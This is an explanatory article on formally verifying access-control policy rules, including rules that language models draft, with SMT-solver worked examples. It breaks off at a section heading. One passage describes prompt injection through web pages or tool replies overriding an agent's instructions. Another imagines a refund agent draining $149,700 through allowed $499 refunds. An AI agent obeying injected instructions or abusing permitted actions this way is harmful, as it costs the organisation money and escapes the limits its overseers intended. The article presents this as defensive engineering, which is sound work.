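# Formal verification of AI-generated policy rules and the anomalies it misses

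## Policy rules, models that write them, and formal checks

Many organisations control who may do what on their computer systems with policy rules, which are machine-readable statements that allow or refuse a request when their conditions hold. Formal verification of these rules means using mathematical logic to prove that a claim about them is true of every request they could receive, for example that no contractor can ever open the payroll file, whatever device they use. Researchers worked on analysing such rules automatically long before language models could write them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now draft access rules, set limits on what AI agents may do and turn legislation into code. Some also propose changes to the rules of systems that are already running.

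### Rules, requests and permit sets

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, gives a compact example in its documentation. An administrator writes in English that the user called "refund-agent" may process refunds of less than $500. Software turns the sentence into a rule in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for this purpose. Without its long identifiers, the rule looks roughly like this:

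```
permit (principal, action == "process_refund", resource)
when { principal.username == "refund-agent" && context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The rule's effect is `permit`. The parentheses contain its scope, which is the users, actions and resources it applies to, and the `when` clause contains its conditions. The refund must be below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 does not meet the conditions. A Cedar rule can instead have the effect `forbid`, and it can include an `unless` clause for exceptions.

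A request specifies who wants to do what, to which resource, and in what circumstances, such as the time, the network address or, as here, the size of the refund. A rule set is all the rules that together decide a request, along with the method for combining them, which can matter as much as the rules do. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule is satisfied and no forbid rule is. It therefore denies a request when no rule applies, and a satisfied forbid rule always overrides a permit rule.

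*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the override with an imaginary to-do-list application. One rule lets every user create a list, and another forbids interns to create lists. When Aaron, an intern, tries to create one, both rules match and the system refuses him. The order of the two rules makes no difference. Firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, often combine rules differently. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) analyses firewalls that check rules in sequence and apply the first match, so reordering the rules can change the result.

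The permit set is the collection of all requests that a rule set allows. If $P_1, \dots, P_m$ are the sets of requests that satisfy each permit rule, and $F_1, \dots, F_n$ those that satisfy each forbid rule, then under Cedar's method

$$\text{permit set} = (P_1 \cup \dots \cup P_m) \setminus (F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n).$$

Adding a permit rule can never shrink the set of allowed requests, and adding a forbid rule can never enlarge it. Editing an existing rule can do either. Raising the refund limit from $500 to $1,000 is a loosening because the rule set then allows some requests it previously refused. Lowering the limit to $200 is a tightening because the rule set then refuses some requests it previously allowed and allows no new ones.

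A schema declares the users, actions, resources and attributes that rules may mention. In the schema for the to-do application, every list has an owner, a group of readers and a group of editors. Cedar's validator, a program that compares rules with the schema, would reject a rule about a list's "department" because lists have no such attribute. It would accept a rule that mentions editors where the author meant readers, because the schema declares both and the validator has no information about which one the author meant.

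### Where models now write the rules

Access requirements often start as sentences in policy documents. Translating them into a formal language is slow, and few people are trained to do it. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) built a pipeline that uses a language model for the translation. The model extracts a decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each sentence. The pipeline compares these with the organisation's schema, and the model then writes code in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used decision engine. They also list the typical faults of models that translate in a single step. For example, a sentence about "the assigned nurse" can become a rule that compiles but admits anyone whose role is nurse.

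Another use is to limit AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by calling tools (functions that look up a record, send a message or move money). The model only produces text, and other software carries out the calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that limits belong in that software, because a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or a tool's reply can redirect the model and override any limit that exists only in the model's instructions. AWS's product for this, announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026), routes an agent's tool calls through a gateway. The gateway is an enforcement point, which holds each request until the rule set allows or denies it. Administrators can describe the rules in plain language and have the product convert them to Cedar. *Sapien*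 (2026) goes further by removing the administrator. Before an agent starts a task, a model reads the user's instruction and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that task alone. An enforcer then checks every tool call against the policy and reports each refusal to the agent so it can try something else.

Turning law into code began without language models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice to New Zealand's Better Rules programme of 2018. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year, and the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a language that places code beside the statutory text it implements. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage, and it concentrates on prescriptive matters such as benefit eligibility and tax calculation. Researchers are now using language models for it. The Beeck Center's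 *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published by Georgetown University researchers in March 2025, documents four experiments on the eligibility rules of two American programmes, food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code. An eligibility rule fits the pattern of a request and a yes-or-no answer quite well, but a tax form returns an amount of money, so claims about its code are claims about that amount.

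In most of these examples a model writes a rule once, and people or programs can examine it before it takes effect. Sapien's policies are short-lived, but each is complete before its task begins. Rules can also change during operation. Microsoft offers an agent for Conditional Access, its system of sign-in rules for organisations. By default, the agent runs every 24 hours and scans for new users, applications and agent identities that no existing policy protects. It can create new policies by itself, but only in a "report-only" mode that records how a policy would have applied without enforcing it. An administrator must approve edits to existing policies before they take effect.

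AI agents give another reason to change rules midway, because they choose their own route to a goal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service, which discloses data that local processing does not. It may be unclear which permissions the task needs until it is under way. A proof applies only to the rule set that was checked, so after a rule is edited, someone has to run the check again or prove that the edit did no harm.

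### Proofs, tests and second opinions

A formal check starts from a claim, such as "nobody except the refund agent can process a refund". Software translates the rule set and the claim into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests that the rules allow but the claim excludes. It passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of numbers, strings and other data makes a formula true. If the solver finds such a request, the request is a counterexample that shows the administrator who else could process a refund and how. If the solver proves that none exists, the claim holds for every request.

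The check is feasible even though there may be infinitely many possible requests. Part of the reason, given in *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016), is that only the attributes a policy mentions can affect its decisions, and a policy mentions finitely many. For example, the refund rule doesn't depend on the weather, so the solver can ignore the weather.

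Testers check a policy by comparing its answers to sample requests with the answers they expect, which can miss errors outside the samples. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example. A photo-sharing site has one long rule that lets people view and comment on their own photos, and on anyone's PNG or JPEG files that are not private. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, which permit owners, permit access to image files, and forbid access to private ones. Most obvious tests pass, because strangers can still open public pictures but not private ones, and owners can open their public pictures. But a refusal overrides a permission, so owners have lost access to their own private photos. A solver-based comparison of the old and new rules shows that the new ones are less permissive. After the developer replaces the separate refusal with an exception inside the image rule, the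 solver proves the two versions equivalent.

One more test, with an owner and a private photo, would have found the same fault, but somebody has to think of that pair, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. If a model writes the tests, an error in its interpretation of the original sentence may also recur in the expected answers. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, whose pipeline generates its tests and rules from the same extracted components, plan to separate the two for this reason. They also state that passing their tests does not establish full equivalence with what the policy's author meant. Han and colleagues express a similar reservation about their tax code. It reproduced every cell of 51 tax returns that the system had never seen, which is strong evidence but does not prove that it would do so for all taxpayers.

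Another approach is to have a second language model judge either the rules or each request as it arrives. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on compiling written policies into fixed checks on tool calls, measures the overhead of judging each request. It compares its checks with PolicyGuard, a system in which a model reads the whole dialogue before every call that would change something. In the NOMOS reimplementation, PolicyGuard made 347 model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations and increased the average running time by 74%. A fixed check runs in microseconds without calling a model. PolicyGuard also performs worse when a different model acts as judge.

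The cost seems to me the lesser issue.

A solver can prove claims about a fixed rule set in advance, whereas a model judge's verdict on one case guarantees nothing about the next. But the model can read the original sentence about the assigned nurse and detect that the rule permits every nurse, while a solver can find that fault only if someone has first stated the restriction formally.

### Rule anomalies and behavioural anomalies

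The word "anomaly" has two meanings in this field. One is a rule anomaly, a fault visible in the rules themselves, such as a conflict, a redundant rule or a rule that never applies. AWS gives the example of a rule that permits refunds when the customer's tier equals "Gold" and also equals "Platinum", where the author wrote "and" instead of "or". No customer has both tiers, so no request can satisfy the conditions, and a solver can detect this without any knowledge of the business.

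People make such mistakes too. Hu and Ahn (2012) cite an earlier finding of anomalies in firewall policies maintained by several administrators, including nine experts. Some anomalies are intentional. When a general rule follows a narrower one with the opposite effect, Al-Shaer and colleagues call only for a warning, because administrators often write exceptions that way.

A behavioural anomaly is unusual conduct in a running system, whether or not it breaks a rule. The idea has a long history in computer security. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, Denning proposed detecting break-ins and other abuse by searching a system's audit records for abnormal patterns of use. Suppose the refund agent normally issues a dozen refunds a day, but one night issues 300, each for $499, to accounts opened that week. The shop loses $149,700, yet all 300 requests are inside the permit set, and a proof that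 the agent cannot refund $500 or more still holds.

This difference determines what a proof can catch. A proof about the rules shows which requests the system will allow, but not which of those requests will arrive, how often, or why. Richer rules can catch somewhat more. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that depend on earlier actions in the same session, for instance by keeping a running total under a budget. Such a rule would have stopped a spree within one session, but only if someone had foreseen that kind of spree and set a limit.

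Even for faults that a solver can find, a proof depends on three things the solver takes as given: the target, the model of the system and the inputs. The target is the formal statement of intent that the rules are checked against. A target that only caps each refund does not limit the nightly total. The model of the system includes the schema, the method for combining rules and the assumption that every tool call passes through the enforcement point. The inputs can include values that the language model supplies. In one of AWS's examples, a discount requires a Platinum customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the language model's tool call.

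## How a rule becomes a formula that a solver can check

A company lets its finance managers issue payments under two restrictions. A manager may pay only during business hours, and the invoice must already be approved, although requests from the corporate network are exempt from the approval requirement. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, take this requirement from a data set that they built for training models to write Cedar, and they describe a natural way to get it wrong. An author may read the network exception as a permission in its own right and give it a separate rule:

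```
permit (principal in Role::"FinanceManager", action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when { context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit (principal in Role::"FinanceManager", action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when { context.corporateNetwork };
```

Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but one matching permit rule is enough to allow a request here. The second rule doesn't mention business hours, so it allows a manager's request from the corporate network at any hour. The exception was meant to remove only the approval requirement, but it also removes the time limit.

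### From text to formula

A parser first turns the text into a tree that records which conditions belong together. A missing bracket stops the process here.

Cedar's validator then compares the tree with the schema, which in this case would declare that every invoice has a yes-or-no attribute called `approved` and that every payment request carries the other two values. It repeats the comparison for each combination of user type, action and resource type that the schema permits. This check matters for security because, as *How We Built Cedar* explains, the running engine ignores any rule that fails with an error, such as one caused by a misspelled attribute. People who lose access because a permit rule was ignored will complain, but a forbid rule can stop applying without anyone noticing.

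Next comes the translation. Let $M$ stand for "the requester is a finance manager", $B$ for "it is business hours", $A$ for "the invoice is approved" and $N$ for "the request comes from the corporate network". Each `&&` in a rule becomes a logical "and" ($\land$), and the two permit rules combine with "or" ($\lor$). A forbid rule would add an "and not" ($\land\,\neg$). The faulty rule set and the intended one become

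$$F = (M \land B \land A) \lor (M \land N), \qquad I = M \land B \land (A \lor N).$$

Cedar's real translator, which its developers call the symbolic compiler, must represent three outcomes in the formula, because a Cedar expression can be true, be false or fail. An expression fails, for example, when a sum exceeds the largest number that Cedar can store. The example above uses only required yes-or-no attributes, so nothing can fail and the four letters are enough.

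### Searching for a request that breaks the claim

The claim to prove is that the written rules allow nothing that the requirement forbids. $I$ is the target here. A claim about every request is awkward to check directly, so the software negates it and asks the solver for one request that $F$ allows and $I$ refuses. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, the query is short:

```
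(declare-const M Bool)
(declare-const B Bool)
(declare-const A Bool)
(declare-const N Bool)
(assert (or (and M B A) (and M N)))    ; the written rules allow it
(assert (not (and M B (or A N))))      ; the requirement refuses it
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

A solver works through this by deduction and trial. Both branches of the first assertion need $M$, so $M$ must be true. Suppose the solver tries $B$ as true. The second assertion then forces $A$ and $N$ to be false, which makes the first assertion fail. So $B$ must be false, and the only remaining way to satisfy the first assertion is to make $N$ true. The value of $A$ makes no difference. The whole query has shrunk to

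$$F \land \neg I \;=\; M \land N \land \neg B.$$

The solver returns `sat`, short for satisfiable, along with an assignment such as $M$ true, $N$ true, $B$ false, $A$ false. This assignment describes a finance manager using an office computer outside business hours to pay an invoice that nobody has approved.

Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 combinations, few enough to check the answer by hand. Both versions refuse the eight combinations in which the requester is not a finance manager, and three more besides. For a finance manager, these five remain:

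| Business hours ($B$) | Invoice approved ($A$) | Corporate network ($N$) | Intended rule | Faulty rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | yes | no | allow | allow |
| yes | no | yes | allow | allow |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | **allow** |
| no | no | yes | refuse | **allow** |

The intended rule allows three combinations, but the faulty rules allow five. To find the second extra request, the software adds an assertion that excludes the first and runs the solver again. With both excluded, the solver returns `unsat`, which means that no other assignment satisfies the formula.

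The solver can also search for a request that the requirement allows but the written rules refuse. This query, $I \land \neg F$, is already unsatisfiable for the faulty rules, so they let managers do everything they should be able to do. Zhou and colleagues call the earlier query a ceiling check, because it bounds what the rules may allow, and this one a floor check. Deleting the second rule and changing the condition of the first to `context.businessHours && (resource.approved || context.corporateNetwork)` repairs the fault. Both queries are then unsatisfiable, so the rules and the requirement allow exactly the same requests.

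Four conditions can be checked without a solver. With 30 yes-or-no conditions, the table would have more than a billion rows, and once a rule mentions an amount or a time it has far more. Suppose the request carried the hour as a number and the rule tested `context.hour >= 9 && context.hour < 17`. A solver for plain true-or-false logic would treat "hour below 17" and "hour above 18" as unrelated variables and might set both to true. An SMT solver combines the logical search with procedures for reasoning about numbers, strings and sets, so it rejects that combination and can return a specific hour in its counterexample. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, measured median times below 20 milliseconds to generate a query and below 40 milliseconds to solve it on the example applications that Cedar's developers publish.

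### What the language has to leave out

This method would not work reliably if people wrote access rules in a general-purpose language such as Python, because no algorithm can determine, for every program in such a language, whether some input makes it return "allow". Cedar's designers therefore restricted what a rule can contain. Cutler and colleagues list what a condition may contain, including comparisons, tests for membership in a group or set, if-then-else, wildcard matching on text, and "and", "or" and "not". A rule cannot contain general loops, and evaluating it cannot change anything, so each rule corresponds to one finite formula. These restrictions also ensure that evaluation always finishes.

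Because of this restriction, a rule can't, for example, add up a manager's last ten payments. To cap the total, the application must calculate it and pass it in with the request, and the solver then treats the number as an arbitrary input.

Group membership was the hard part to preserve. Groups can contain other groups, and in any real organisation no group contains itself, even indirectly. A solver doesn't enforce this unless the formula requires it. In one of Torlak's examples, about a catalogue of online courses, the solver's raw answer included a category that was its own ancestor. A statement that begins "for every group" could rule out such cycles, but statements of that form can make solvers run out of time or stop without an answer. Cedar's compiler instead imposes the no-cycles condition only on the users, groups and resources that a rule can refer to, which are finite in number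 because the rule has no loops. A later step treats everything else in the solver's answer as belonging to no group, which doesn't change how the rules evaluate.

Before Cedar, AWS already checked access rules this way in the older language that controls access to its cloud services. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into the formula "some allow statement matches and no deny statement does" and compares it with another policy. The paper's example concerns a folder of university exam papers. Policy X lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows whatever X allows. Y also allows much more. A stranger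 on the internet can read the answers because they are not a student, and anyone can read a class roster stored in the same folder.

Users of Zelkova write the target as another policy, so they don't have to learn logic. The older language it checks also has no loops, but it allows wildcards in names, which can produce surprisingly hard problems. Two standard solvers failed to determine whether any text matches the pattern `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where each star stands for any run of characters. No text does, because the first star of the second pattern can absorb the extra "b". Zelkova ran three solvers in parallel and took the first answer. It answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and returned "unknown" if time ran out or a policy contained something it could not translate. Showing the user a specific offending request was still future work.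 According to Torlak, Zelkova is now called a billion times a day.

The ability to compare policies also influenced NVIDIA's recent choice of Cedar as the policy language for OpenShell, software that confines AI agents to a sandbox, a restricted environment where a policy controls what they can reach. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives as one reason that policy comparison in Cedar is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the correct yes or no. Raman's other reasons are that Cedar is an open industry standard and that it offers a path to temporal policies, which take account of when things happen or in what order. Comparison is valuable for a sandbox because a long-running agent's permissions may change while it works. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces OpenShell's policy prover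 for this situation.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker can mistakenly approve a rule set that has the fault, or report a fault that isn't there. AWS defines a guarantee against each error for its Cedar tools. An analysis is sound if every property it confirms holds in every possible scenario, and complete if every violation it reports occurs in at least one scenario. Neither guarantee is much use alone. A program that reported a violation for every rule set would be sound, since it would never confirm anything, and a program that approved every rule set would be complete.

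According to Torlak, Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, which means it can raise false alarms but not give false approvals. False approvals are worse in a security tool because they can expose data, whereas a false alarm gives somebody an unnecessary investigation. False alarms still do damage if an administrator or a model responds by "fixing" a correct rule. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its translation would be sound, complete and decidable, and they know of no earlier authorization language that has all three properties.

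Torlak proves a theorem about one basic check, whether a rule set denies everything. If the check reports success, the rule set refuses every well-formed request. If it returns a counterexample, that request is well-formed and the rule set allows it. "Well-formed" covers the data about users and resources as well as the request itself. The data must match the schema, contain an entry for every user, group or resource that anything refers to, and have no cycles among its groups. Torlak notes that without the requirement for these entries, incomplete data could violate nearly any interesting property. The theorem therefore does not cover applications that give Cedar incomplete records.

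### What remains on trust

A proof about a rule set is reliable only if the translator, the solver and the engine that decides live requests all work correctly. If the translator turned "less than 500" into "at most 500", the solver would produce a valid proof about the wrong formula. The proof would also be unreliable if the solver made an error or the engine decided requests differently from the formula.

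Researchers have reduced the need for trust most in the translator. Cedar's designers first supported their translator with a pen-and-paper proof covering part of the language. SymCert replaces this with proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, so a computer checks every step. The central theorem is that evaluating a rule and evaluating its translated formula on the same request always give matching results, errors included. Other theorems cover the code that combines permit and forbid rules, the constraints on groups, and the conversion of a solver's raw answer into a concrete request. This conversion is hard because the solver describes an infinite world of users and groups, while a useful counterexample has to be finite.

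The proofs run to almost 22,000 lines, for about 2,200 lines of working code, and took 505 hours. An earlier attempt in another verification language, Dafny, had reached roughly 8,000 lines for a subset of Cedar and was too fragile to maintain. Torlak reports that the proofs caught subtle bugs in the handling of errors and in the code that simplifies formulas. With those proofs in place, writing five kinds of check on top of SymCert and proving them all correct took one working day.

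Torlak's theorems assume that the solver is correct. If the solver returns a counterexample, anyone can feed that request to the engine and see whether it gets through. An `unsat` reply deserves less confidence because it provides no request to test. Some solvers can write out a proof of unsatisfiability for a separate program to check, which would make an `unsat` reply more trustworthy, but SymCert accepts the reply without such a proof.

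According to *How We Built Cedar*, the developers wrote a compact model of the engine in Lean and proved, among other things, that a satisfied forbid rule always leads to denial, that the order of rules never matters, and that a rule the validator accepts never fails with a type error. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, which is better suited to fast production software. Nobody has proved that the two agree, so the developers generate millions of random rules and requests every day and compare the answers. By the time of the paper, trying to prove the validator correct had exposed four bugs, including one that could have made the model of the validator run forever, and random testing had found 21 more. Testing the code that reads and formats rules, which had no Lean model, found eight of those 21. Torlak's November 2024 slides on Cedar give higher counts, six from the proofs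 and 26 from testing.

SymCert is divided the same way. AWS's developers rewrote it in Rust for their production analysis service and use the Lean version as a reference for daily random testing. The theorems therefore apply directly only to the Lean version, and testing is what connects them to the service. AWS's claim that its proven translation ensures that results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production" is slightly stronger than what the proofs establish. Still, a disagreement would have to go undetected through years of daily comparison on millions of cases, and I expect mistakes elsewhere, especially in the target, to be far more common.

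### A verifier with a third verdict

Developers embed Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) in other software to write conditions, including authorization rules. According to the project's home page, *CEL*, the language is also deliberately less powerful than a general-purpose language and can read only the data that the surrounding application supplies. But it is more permissive than Cedar in that developers can extend it with their own functions.

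Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) announced a formal verifier for CEL, motivated mainly by rules that AI agents write or rewrite. In one example, a rule allows network ports 80 and 443 in production, and an agent shortens it to `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new version also allows port 443 outside production. The verifier translates both versions into formulas for Z3, a widely used SMT solver, and returns "Violated" along with that case. Once someone restores the brackets, it returns "Verified".

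A third verdict, "Inconclusive", exists mainly because of custom functions. A rule may call a company's own function, such as `isTrustedVendor`. The solver can't analyze the code inside it and treats every return value as possible, so it may build a counterexample around a result that the real function would never give. Google's tool reports a suspected violation as inconclusive if it depends on such a function. Google says that every remaining "Violated" is a real, reproducible bug. Cedar avoids the problem by not letting authors define functions. Its developers add each new function to the language together with a translation, which takes extra work. Extending SymCert to support dates and durations, with 15 functions for handling them, took eight days.

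The CEL verifier also limits how deep it searches. Data in CEL can nest, as in a list of lists, and the user sets a depth limit to control how much computation it takes to compare such structures. The verifier cannot find a fault that appears only below that depth. In 2018, Backes and colleagues raised the general objection, about an earlier tool for another policy language, that bounding an analysis makes it unsound. In its announcement, Google promises "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs" but does not specify which verdict a comparison receives when it reaches the limit. The limit hardly matters for rules about ports, roles and yes-or-no flags, because these have no nesting. For rules that compare deeply nested data, "Verified" may mean only that the verifier found no fault down to the chosen depth.

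## Questions about a rule set that a solver can settle

A solver can settle a property of a rule set if the requests that violate it can be described in terms of the sets that the rules define. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all requests that fit the schema, $P$ the set of requests that match at least one permit rule, and $F$ the set of requests that match at least one forbid rule. The permit set is then $S = P \setminus F$. To check a property, the solver searches some combination of these sets for a member. Some checks need only the rules, while others compare the rules with a target.

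### Faults that show without a target

Much of the vocabulary for faulty rules comes from research on firewalls. Al-Shaer and Hamed, in *Firewall policy advisor for anomaly discovery and rule editing* (2003), presented a tool for finding such faults, and they extended the analysis to networks with several firewalls in *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls* (2004). By 2005 Al-Shaer and colleagues distinguished five classes of anomaly within a single firewall:

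- A shadowed rule never takes effect, because an earlier rule with a different action matches everything it matches.
- Correlated rules have different actions and partly overlap, so their order decides what happens to the overlap.
- A generalisation is a broad rule that follows a narrower one with the opposite action.
- A redundant rule can be deleted without changing any decision.
- An irrelevant rule concerns traffic that never passes through the firewall, which a tool can detect only with a map of the network.

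They treat shadowing and redundancy as errors, and correlation and generalisation as warnings.

*FAME* (2010), a paper on a later tool, points out that these definitions compare only two rules at a time. Suppose rule 1 blocks ports 1 to 100, rule 2 blocks ports 101 to 200, and rule 3 accepts ports 1 to 200. Compared with either earlier rule alone, rule 3 is a generalisation, which produces only a warning. But rules 1 and 2 together block everything rule 3 matches, so it never takes effect. A solver can test rule $i$ against all earlier rules at once by checking whether $N_i \subseteq N_1 \cup \dots \cup N_{i-1}$, where $N_i$ is the traffic that matches rule $i$.

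Cedar rules have no order, so the checks take a slightly different form. The examples here omit each rule's scope and concern a single action, issuing a refund. The simplest fault is a rule that never applies because no request can meet its conditions, $P_i = \varnothing$:

```
permit when { context.amount < 100 &&
              context.amount > 500 };
```

A whole rule set can also allow everything ($S = \Omega$) or nothing ($S = \varnothing$). Neither of the next two rules allows every refund, but together they do:

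```
permit when { context.amount < 500 };
permit when { context.amount >= 500 };
```

AWS's Cedar Analysis tool checks for the opposite fault, complete denial, separately for each combination of user type, action and resource type. Zelkova, AWS's checker for its older policy language, has built-in checks for access open to anyone. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue that should accept messages from one named source. A variant of the comparison operator, different only by a prefix, makes the condition true whenever a request names no source, so anybody can send a message.

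A conflict is a request that matches both a permit rule and a forbid rule, $P_i \cap F_j \neq \varnothing$:

```
permit when { context.amount < 500 };
forbid when { context.newAccount };
```

A $50 refund to a new account matches both. Cedar refuses it, probably as the author wanted, so a tool that reported every such overlap as an error would produce a lot of noise. AWS's tool reports only the extreme case, in which forbid rules cover everything that a permit rule matches, $P_i \subseteq F$:

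```
permit when { context.newAccount && context.amount < 500 };
forbid when { context.newAccount };
```

This is the closest Cedar equivalent of shadowing in a firewall. Confusingly, AWS uses the term "shadowed permit" for something else, a permit rule whose requests another permit rule already allows. Al-Shaer and colleagues would call that rule redundant:

```
permit when { context.amount < 500 };
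permit when { context.amount < 200 };
```

The second rule is redundant. In general, a permit rule is redundant if $P_i \setminus F \subseteq P_{-i}$, where $P_{-i}$ is the set of requests that match some other permit rule. Deleting a shadowed rule doesn't change any decision either, so *MISCONFIGURATION MANAGEMENT* (2019) excludes shadowed rules from its definition of redundancy, which gives each fault a single label. Two identical rules are each reported as redundant, but deleting both can change the permit set.

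A request that no rule covers lies in $\Omega \setminus (P \cup F)$:

```
permit when { context.amount < 500 };
forbid when { context.amount > 500 };
```

A refund of exactly $500 matches neither rule. Cedar refuses it by default, so gaps are normal and every request still gets a decision. XACML, an older standard language for access policies, has a separate answer, "not-applicable", for uncovered requests. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) shows how a gap in an XACML policy can cause harm. Its example policy let students receive final grades and had no rule about students assigning them. An XACML request can contain several actions, so a student could ask to receive a grade and assign one in the same request, and the permission for the first action let the second through.

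Finally, a rule can fail with an error on some requests. If $E_i$ is the set of requests on which rule $i$ fails, the check is whether $E_i = \varnothing$:

```
permit when { context.amount < 500 };
forbid when { context.amount + context.fee > 500 };
```

If the fee is close to the largest number that Cedar can store, the addition overflows. Cedar then ignores the forbid rule, and a $100 refund with that fee goes through.

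Experienced people write rules with anomalies too. Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write firewall rules for two sets of requirements and ran their tool on the answers. For a single firewall, with 40 rules on average, anomalies amounted to about 8% of the number of rules for experts and 27% for beginners. For a network with three firewalls and about 90 rules, the figures were 18% and 39%. These percentages are rough because the 12 people were spread over three levels of experience.

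### Checks against a target

The basic comparison is containment, $S_A \subseteq S_B$, which holds when rule set $A$ allows nothing that rule set $B$ refuses. To check this, the solver searches $S_A \setminus S_B$ for a counterexample.

```
A:  permit when { context.amount < 200 };
B:  permit when { context.amount < 500 };
```

Here $A$ is contained in $B$, but $B$ is not contained in $A$, because $B$ also allows a refund of $300. Two rule sets are equivalent, $S_A = S_B$, if each contains the other, as with `amount < 500` and `!(amount >= 500)`. Running both searches gives one of the four verdicts of AWS's tool: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable (each rule set allows something the other refuses).

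Organisations seldom have a complete second rule set to serve as the target. They are more likely to have partial requirements, each about one kind of request. Zhou and colleagues therefore attach a domain $D$ to every check, meaning the requests that the requirement concerns. With $C$ for the requests that a ceiling tolerates, $L$ for those that a floor guarantees, and $W$ for those that belong to a workflow, the three checks are

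$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ceiling:}\quad & S \cap D \subseteq C,\\
\text{floor:}\quad & L \cap D \subseteq S,\\
\text{workflow:}\quad & S \cap W \cap D \neq \varnothing.
\end{aligned}
$$

Without the domain, a ceiling on refunds would also forbid looking up an order. Zelkova's users get the same effect by writing a target that also allows unrelated actions. To require that people read a university department's files only from the university's network, they write one statement that allows reading from that network and a second that allows every unrelated action. Any request that the policy allows but the target doesn't must be an attempt to read a file from outside the network.

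Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, apply the checks to a musician who shares an unreleased album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo:

```
ceiling:  only the band or the producer downloads, and never under embargo
floor:    a band member can download any track that is not under embargo
```

A second floor covers the producer. Because the requirements list every way to download, the two floors together require exactly what the ceiling allows, and only one set of permitted requests passes. If the requirements left some cases open, the ceiling would allow more than the floors require, and any rule set between them would pass. To demonstrate a failure, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy. The solver returned a request in which the producer, who is not in the band, downloads an embargoed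 track.

Ceilings alone are easy to satisfy, since a rule set that refuses everything passes all of them. Floors prevent that, but their author has to specify exactly who must get access. Sometimes an organisation knows only that somebody must be able to do a job:

```
workflow:  somebody can approve a refund of $500 or more
rule:      permit when { principal.isManager && context.amount < 500 };
```

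The rule fails this check because no approval of $500 or more is possible. A workflow check passes if the solver finds a request, whereas a ceiling or floor check fails. A failed workflow check therefore produces no counterexample, and whoever repairs the rule learns only that some request in the group must become possible. Passing the check also shows little, because one odd request is enough, such as an approval that only one manager can give and only on Sundays.

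### A tidy rule set that is wrong

The faulty finance-manager rules, which let a manager on the corporate network pay invoices outside business hours, pass every check that needs no target. Each of the two rules applies to some requests, and together they neither allow nor refuse everything. Neither is a forbid rule, so they can't conflict or shadow each other. Neither is redundant, because only the first allows a payment from outside the corporate network and only the second allows one at night. All the attributes are required yes-or-no values, so no rule can fail with an error.

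Only a search for uncovered requests finds anything, and its result is misleading. Of the 16 combinations of conditions, 11 match no rule, and Cedar correctly refuses them by default. The corrected rule leaves 13 uncovered, so by this measure the correction appears to make the rule set worse.

The rules do fail a ceiling, because the ceiling includes the one fact they lack, which is that the business-hours limit has no exception. An anomaly scan can't supply that fact. The faulty version would be correct for a company that wanted its office network exempt from both restrictions, and a scan that flagged it there would be wrong. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system, whose preliminary checks "detect only an atom that cannot be correct". An atom is one small machine-written condition, and before a reviewer sees it, the solver confirms that it allows some requests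 but not all, and never fails with an error.

A high pass rate on such checks is therefore modest evidence that the rules do what was intended. In *PACE* (2025), Samdaliri and Yao had ChatGPT-5 write 1,000 firewall rules. They checked the rules for conflicts, ambiguous outcomes and similar faults, and against lists of essential services and trusted addresses. The verifier accepted 963 and found no conflicts. The lists capture a little of the intent, such as not blocking the company's own database. But a rule that blocks a harmless outside address instead of the attacker's would pass every check.

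Zhou and colleagues tested rules against full sets of floors, ceilings and workflow checks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar for 98% and 100% of 375 test scenarios, respectively, but their rules passed every check in only 34% and 31%. "Valid" here means that the rules parse and fit the schema. This is a less strict test than an anomaly scan, so a scan might have caught some of the failures.

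### What changed between two versions

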